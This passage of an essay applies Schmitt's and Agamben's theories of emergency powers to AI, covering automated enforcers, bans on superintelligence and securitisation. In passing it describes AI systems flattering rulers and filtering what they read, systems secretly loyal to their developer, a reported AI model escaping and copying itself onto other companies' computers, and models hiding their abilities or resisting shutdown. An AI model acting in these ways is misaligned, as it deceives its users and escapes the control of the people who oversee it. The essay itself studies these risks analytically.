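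A narrower rule, that a machine must never obstruct a legislature or a court, might work better. Whatever the merits of Yoon's decree, the Assembly had the right to vote on it. A machine following this rule could leave judgement of the decree itself to the legislature and the courts, and would need much less legal judgement of its own. The rule would not stop every abuse, because some dangerous orders are lawful. A machine that checked only whether an order was legal would obey an American president who misused powers gained simply by declaring an emergency, whereas a human officer might still refuse on moral grounds.

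Schmitt would presumably ask who decides what the machine treats as law. Whoever can retrain it during a crisis could make it obedient again, and Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards. A legislature could make this harder by requiring its own consent, or a court's, before anyone changed the system. The ruler would then not have the final say, provided the engineers had built the restriction well enough to withstand attempts to bypass it.

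### What a ruler would still depend on

Robots need people to build, program and repair them, so even a ruler with a machine army would need some human help. The political theorist Roger Berkowitz considers this in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), an essay on Arendt and drones, and replies that maintaining a machine is much easier to justify to oneself than arresting or killing a dissident. An engineers' strike may also take weeks to disable machines that already work, while soldiers can stop a coup by refusing orders the same night. A supplier who could turn the machines off remotely would be a stronger check on the ruler, but would also have power over the government that no voter had approved.

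In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal theorist Scott Veitch argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Such states rely on fear of punishment and on loyalty to the nation or the party, and AI agents feel neither. Nobody can imprison them, and they may move or copy themselves elsewhere. Their "machine loyalty" would only imitate human loyalty.

But a ruler doesn't need devotion from enforcers who reliably follow his orders, just as he doesn't need loyalty from a rifle. Veitch's objection works only if AI agents turn out to be as unpredictable as he expects. In that case the ruler risks losing control of them, which might end his rule without helping the people he governs.

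Veitch also argues that law will have nothing to apply to. He uses the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl's word "a-legality" for conduct that the law can class as neither legal nor illegal. Criminal law works by threatening people, and he compares directing it at an AI agent with reading a statute to a horse. This differs from a state of exception because nobody has suspended the law, which is still in force but has no one to address.

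The argument is plausible for an AI system that acts on nobody's instructions, but weaker for emergency rule, where a person gives the order. South Korea's courts convicted Yoon for operations that other people carried out, and a court could also convict a president who sent robots to a parliament. Arresting that president would be harder. Yoon's human guards resisted his arrest but eventually gave way, and machines that obeyed only him might not have.

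A ruler may also come to depend on AI to know whether there is an emergency. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI systems to the ministers who served China's emperors. Zhao Gao, chancellor in the third century BC, presented a deer at court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer, and after that nobody dared to contradict him. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried urgent military messages came to control which reports reached the emperor first. Ming secretaries attached a draft reply to each document, and emperors usually approved it. AI systems can now fill all three roles by flattering their users, selecting what they read and drafting their decisions.

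Niu cites Schmitt's definition of the sovereign and argues that rulers who rely on a system to prepare their information gradually lose the ability to recognise an exception and decide on it. They keep the formal right to decide, but the system shapes the result. The historical cases show that this can happen with human intermediaries. Niu's statistical test adds little on this point because it concerns what the public learns, not what rulers know. In ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, AI failures became less likely to appear in a public database as governments put more services online. Niu accepts that the better-run states may simply have been safer.

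The historical argument is still a serious objection to the view that AI will make one person all-powerful. A ruler who no longer needed his generals could still act on a false alarm from his own systems. If those systems were secretly loyal to their developer, as in Forethought's second route, the developer could choose when the ruler saw an emergency. The machines would enforce the ruler's order as effectively as they would in a real emergency.

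### How close this is, and what it does to the theory

No government can yet rule through machines alone. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that military AI systems were designed to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. Police and armies mostly use AI to find and select people, while humans still make the arrests and fight the wars. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) studies six of these AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, the Israeli military's Lavender and a policing platform in China.

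But human officers may protect less than they seem to. Sania and colleagues found that human oversight often existed only on paper, because the people using the systems did not comply with it. An officer who approves whatever the system recommends is still an enforcer, but is unlikely to refuse. Some of the check that Arendt described could therefore disappear even if the number of officers stayed the same.

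If automation went much further, deciding on an exception and enforcing it would become almost a single act. Neither Schmitt nor Arendt wrote this, but it follows from combining their ideas. Schmitt's sovereign needs others to carry out his decision, and claiming that the state is in danger helps to persuade them. A ruler with reliable machines would have fewer people to persuade and so less reason to claim an emergency. He might still claim one to reassure foreign governments, or to keep the cooperation of companies and workers he needed. But he could also leave the constitution formally in force and ignore it, which would be closer to Agamben's undeclared exception than to anything in Schmitt.

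The framework may therefore be most useful during the transition to automated enforcement, while leaders still need legislators to pay for the machines, companies to supply them and officers to hand over their work. An emergency gives leaders a good argument for persuading all three groups. A hurried purchase of automated police or weapons under emergency rules, while parliament and the courts are still working normally, might then be the measure to watch.

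## Whether talk of exception exaggerates or dismisses AI dangers

When leaders call a danger grave, supporters of strong action may mistake its gravity for proof that extraordinary powers are warranted, and critics may mistake the political use of the danger for proof that it is unreal.

### From grave danger to emergency powers

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory of securitisation. A speaker, usually someone with authority, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, to justify acting at once and setting the usual rules aside. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, because it studies how people use such claims.

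Human extinction is about the largest threat anyone can name, so almost any measure looks small beside it. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), the American legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. Frazier does not rule out a real emergency, and his earlier article, *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024), examined how state governments would carry on after an AI disaster.

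American officials have already turned to one crisis law in dealing with AI companies, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to give the president authority over domestic industry. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests. *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, an opinion piece in The Hill, called this an abuse of a law meant for wartime shortages. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to an article by Rozenshtein quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026). Only Biden's order fits Frazier's warning well, because it was based on fear of dangerous AI. Hegseth was trying to win a dispute with a supplier, which suggests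 that officials may use such powers on AI companies even when they don't fear a catastrophe.

### Sanders and Miotti

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress" (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). He said AI might escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

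The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency, and no vote followed. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pass a bill that he and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has been stuck in a Senate committee since September, and Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

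Sanders therefore used the language of securitisation to ask for an ordinary statute. Schmitt's sovereign decides alone, whereas Sanders needs majorities in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. His bill does have a weakness that liberal constitutionalists would notice. The pause ends when the agency finishes its rules, not on a fixed date, so a slow agency could prolong it for years. Congress could solve this with a deadline, but it would have less control over a president who adopted Sanders's description of AI and formally declared an emergency, since the declaration alone would give the president many statutory powers.

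Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also argues for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He says nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so countries should prohibit it at home and agree by treaty to stop it elsewhere. He thinks inspectors could check compliance because satellites can see large data centres and because the most advanced chips come almost entirely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines from one Dutch company. Member countries could use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the treaty who tried to build superintelligence. He warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

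This is a programme of statutes and treaties, and Miotti says it is within reach of "existing tools of statecraft". But the United States usually imposes economic sanctions, one of those tools, under a declared national emergency. A ban could therefore add to the number of standing emergencies unless Congress wrote the sanctions into the statute.

Campaigners in Britain have also worked through parliament. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. The former defence secretary Des Browne, in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, compares the danger to nuclear war but still proposes a domestic ban followed by a coalition of states. None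 of these campaigners claims a right to act if the legislature refuses.

Ordinary law can still concentrate power. In 2025 thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The Marketing AI Institute reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball asked how anyone could prove it safe without building it. He concluded that enforcing the ban would require an officially approved institution to develop superintelligence, and that this would put the technology in the hands of governments, which already have armies and police. His objection is weaker against a permanent ban like the one in Sanders's bill, which would need no such institution but would still need an agency with wide powers of inspection.

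### Agamben's mistake about Covid-19

On February 26, 2020, Agamben published a short essay called *The Invention of an Epidemic*. Italy had sealed off eleven northern towns, and about a dozen people had died. Agamben called the measures irrational and unfounded, citing a statement from Italy's National Research Council that most infections resembled flu and only about 4 per cent of patients needed intensive care. He asked why officials and the media were spreading panic. His main answer drew on his older thesis that states of exception have become routine. He argued that terrorism no longer served to justify them, so an invented epidemic offered an ideal pretext. He added that frightened people want safety and accept limits on their freedom to get it.

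Within two weeks the government had locked down the whole country, and by the end of March Italy had counted more than 12,000 deaths. Agamben had quoted a figure of 4 per cent for patients needing intensive care, which should have worried him. If 200,000 people fell ill at about the same time, 8,000 of them would need intensive care, and Italy had only about 5,000 intensive care beds.

The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, a friend of Agamben's, replied the next day in *Viral Exception*. He pointed out that flu had a vaccine and the new virus did not, and that the virus seemed far deadlier. He agreed that the exception was becoming the rule, but he blamed the growing connections between people across the world rather than a plan by governments, which he thought were only doing what the situation demanded. He also recalled that decades earlier, when doctors said he needed a heart transplant,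 Agamben had advised him to ignore them. Nancy believed he would have died if he had followed Agamben's advice.

Agamben changed his argument in March, writing in *Clarifications* that the question was what the response did to ethics and politics, not how serious the disease was. Italians had given up work, friendship and even funerals to stay alive, and he asked what a society was worth if it valued only survival. This argument is better because it could be right even if the disease was deadly.

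Agamben also had a point about the law. The prime minister restricted people's movements by his own decrees, under emergency legislation that parliament approved only afterwards, the practice he had described in *State of Exception*. But the state of emergency ended in March 2022, after 26 months.

Benjamin Bratton, an American theorist of technology, argued in *The Revenge of the Real* (2021) that a philosophy which treats all public health measures as forms of control cannot tell good government from bad. A virus spreads whatever people believe about it, and a society needs tests, data and models to respond. He thought many people died because governments did too little of this. His criticism also applies to AI, since an inspector who examines a dangerous model and a police force that tracks dissidents both practise surveillance, but for very different purposes.

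Some sceptics about AI reason as Agamben did in February 2020. *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a commentary in the conservative American outlet The Daily Wire, accuses people who warn about AI hackers of trying to "stoke as much fear as possible". It accepts that such hackers will be a problem, but argues that nuclear power plants and most other critical infrastructure are not connected to the internet. Engineers can check this claim plant by plant, but the accusation about motives has no bearing on whether an attack would work.

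### How grave the danger is, and which powers it warrants

A grave danger justifies extraordinary powers only if there is also reason to think ordinary law would be too slow or too weak, and some chance that the measures will work.

If an AI model escaped and began copying itself onto other companies' computers, officials might learn of it late and have only hours to stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to notice the escape of July 2026. An order to disconnect the affected machines for a few days could be justified without waiting for a legislature to meet. Superintelligence might be a greater danger, but building it takes years and very large data centres, so legislatures have time to act. A president who ruled by decree to prevent it would need some further justification.

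Officials can also claim emergency powers when the emergency is doubtful. In January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly because new technology would need so much electricity. The New Republic's *How Trump's "Emergency" Powers Could Become Permanent* argues that no such emergency existed and that the purpose was to approve more fossil fuel projects. Data centres use a great deal of power, but their demand grows slowly enough for ordinary planning. Trump had used a similar shortcut in 2019. Goitein notes that he said "I didn't need to do this" when he declared an emergency to pay for a border wall.

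In the last combination, the danger turns out to be unreal but the powers were still warranted. In November 2026, outages disrupted American banks, air travel and email, and many people suspected AI-assisted hackers. According to Giella, the administration said there had been no major coordinated attack. If officials had cut off a few networks for a day while they investigated, they could have been right on the evidence they had, even though there was no such attack. They would have been wrong to keep the networks off once they knew there had been none.

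These cases also show why suspecting motives can be useful. A president who gains from an emergency has a reason to overstate it, so people should ask for better evidence, but they still have to examine that evidence.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Critics of existential-risk talk often say that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. If so, even a well-founded warning could do political harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about distraction in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its present harms or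 its benefits.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

The result counts against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry to share out. But the participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas critics have in mind years of news coverage. Legislators' time and foundations' money are also limited, so the two concerns could compete for them even if they do not compete in people's minds. The experiments did not test whether fear of catastrophe makes people more willing to accept emergency powers, which is Frazier's worry. A similar experiment could test this by asking participants to judge a specific measure, such as letting the president shut down data centres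 without a vote.

### What critical theorists see in the framework

Critical theorists value Schmitt and Agamben for making people ask who decides that a measure is necessary, and what that person gains. This is worth asking about AI because the companies that warn of extinction are also building the technology, and they can present themselves as the only people responsible enough to do it. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan similarly argues that predictions of superintelligence give authority to the people who make them. Palladium's *Frontier Panic* compares AI safety to climate politics. It accepts that some of the risks are real, but objects that people who speak "in humanity's name" use these risks to make much broader claims about how humans and machines should develop.

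The argument works best when it doesn't depend on how large the danger is. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, people could reasonably ask why officials had acted against one company and what those officials got in return, whether or not the model was dangerous.

Defenders of the warnings can reply that many come from people with little to gain. Curi (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* that Sanders relied on the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and on more than 1,000 other scientists. Even a company that expects to profit from regulation may have found a dangerous flaw in its own model, and only tests can settle that. Critical theorists have written much more about the language of AI risk than about the technical evidence for it, so they seldom address this point.

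### Why liberal constitutionalists distrust it

Liberal constitutionalists complain that the framework makes lawlessness look inevitable. If every emergency shows that law gives way to power, there is little reason to write better emergency laws. McQuillan came close to this conclusion when he called data protection law a futile strategy.

Jef Huysmans, in *The Jargon of Exception* (2008), objects that Agamben sets sovereign power directly against bare life and leaves out the society in between. This omits courts, associations and protesters, who often decide how an emergency turns out, as the crowd outside South Korea's parliament did. Nomi Lazar, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), rejects the sharp line between normal times and exceptions. She argues that people value both safety and rights at all times, and that an emergency changes how urgent each is. Officials therefore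 remain answerable even when they use unusual powers.

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus draws a distinction that fits AI better than Schmitt's. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he separates legal black holes, where no law applies, from grey holes, where legal procedures exist but constrain officials so little that they can do almost as they please. He thinks grey holes are worse because they make arbitrary power look lawful. The order against Fable 5 resembles a grey hole because it cited a real statute but gave the company few reasons and no clear way to appeal.

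Liberals can also point to many practical limits. About nine in ten countries have constitutions that set rules for declaring emergencies, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022). The Cato Institute wants presidential declarations to expire after about 20 days unless Congress approves them, with a new vote every year. In Notice & Comment, the law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos propose clear expiry dates for emergency measures and a test for courts to apply to them. The legal scholar Jon Truby wants countries to agree on warning signs, shutdown measures and a single channel of communication before any loss of control over AI, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. A legal memorandum from the Heritage Foundation (2023) says that debates about Schmitt, however interesting,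 "are not useful to Congress".

A critical theorist would answer that such limits tend to decay. Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin, two law professors who want to curb emergency powers, write that many of these powers have become "near-blank checks", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). But the history of one limit suggests a more ordinary explanation than Schmitt's. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by simple majorities, without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about another law, that Congress could not use this kind of veto, which made the safeguard much weaker. A rule that emergencies expire unless Congress approves them would avoid the problem, because the president would then need the votes to continue one. Schmitt is still useful for predicting that presidents will resist such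 a rule.

### Why researchers on existential risk mostly do without it

Researchers on existential risk seldom cite Schmitt or Agamben, even when they discuss the same dangers. Forethought's analysis of AI-enabled coups, for example, does not use a theory of sovereignty. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), they treated loss of control and concentrated power as separate problems.

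Some work in this field shows why critical theorists are nervous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how the world could survive a technology that let small groups destroy civilisation. One possibility he considered was making everyone wear a device that recorded them constantly. He acknowledged that such surveillance could lead to tyranny, and argued only that the danger to civilisation would count in favour of surveillance.

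Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, worries about emergency powers themselves. He calls governments' tendency to abuse them in a crisis the "stomp reflex". In *Democratising Risk* (2021), he and Carla Zoe Cremer argued that a small group of experts should not decide for everyone how to deal with existential risks. Kemp's position shows that someone can take extinction seriously and distrust emergency rule for the same reason, because both can do irreversible damage.

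The two sides rarely answer each other directly. Huysmans, Dyzenhaus and Lazar wrote about terrorism and earlier emergencies, before the AI systems now in dispute existed, so applying their arguments to AI takes some guesswork.

Researchers on existential risk have good reason to use other frameworks when they study loss of control. Schmitt asks who decides, but in a full loss of control no human does. Agamben describes people whom the law abandons when it is suspended, but an AI system that ignored the law would not need to suspend it. Neither theory helps an engineer find out whether a model is hiding its abilities or whether a shutdown command will work. A defender of the framework could reply that people will make many decisions before they lose control, including who may order a shutdown and whether to believe the first warning. Schmitt's question applies to those decisions, though answering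 it would not ensure that a shutdown works.
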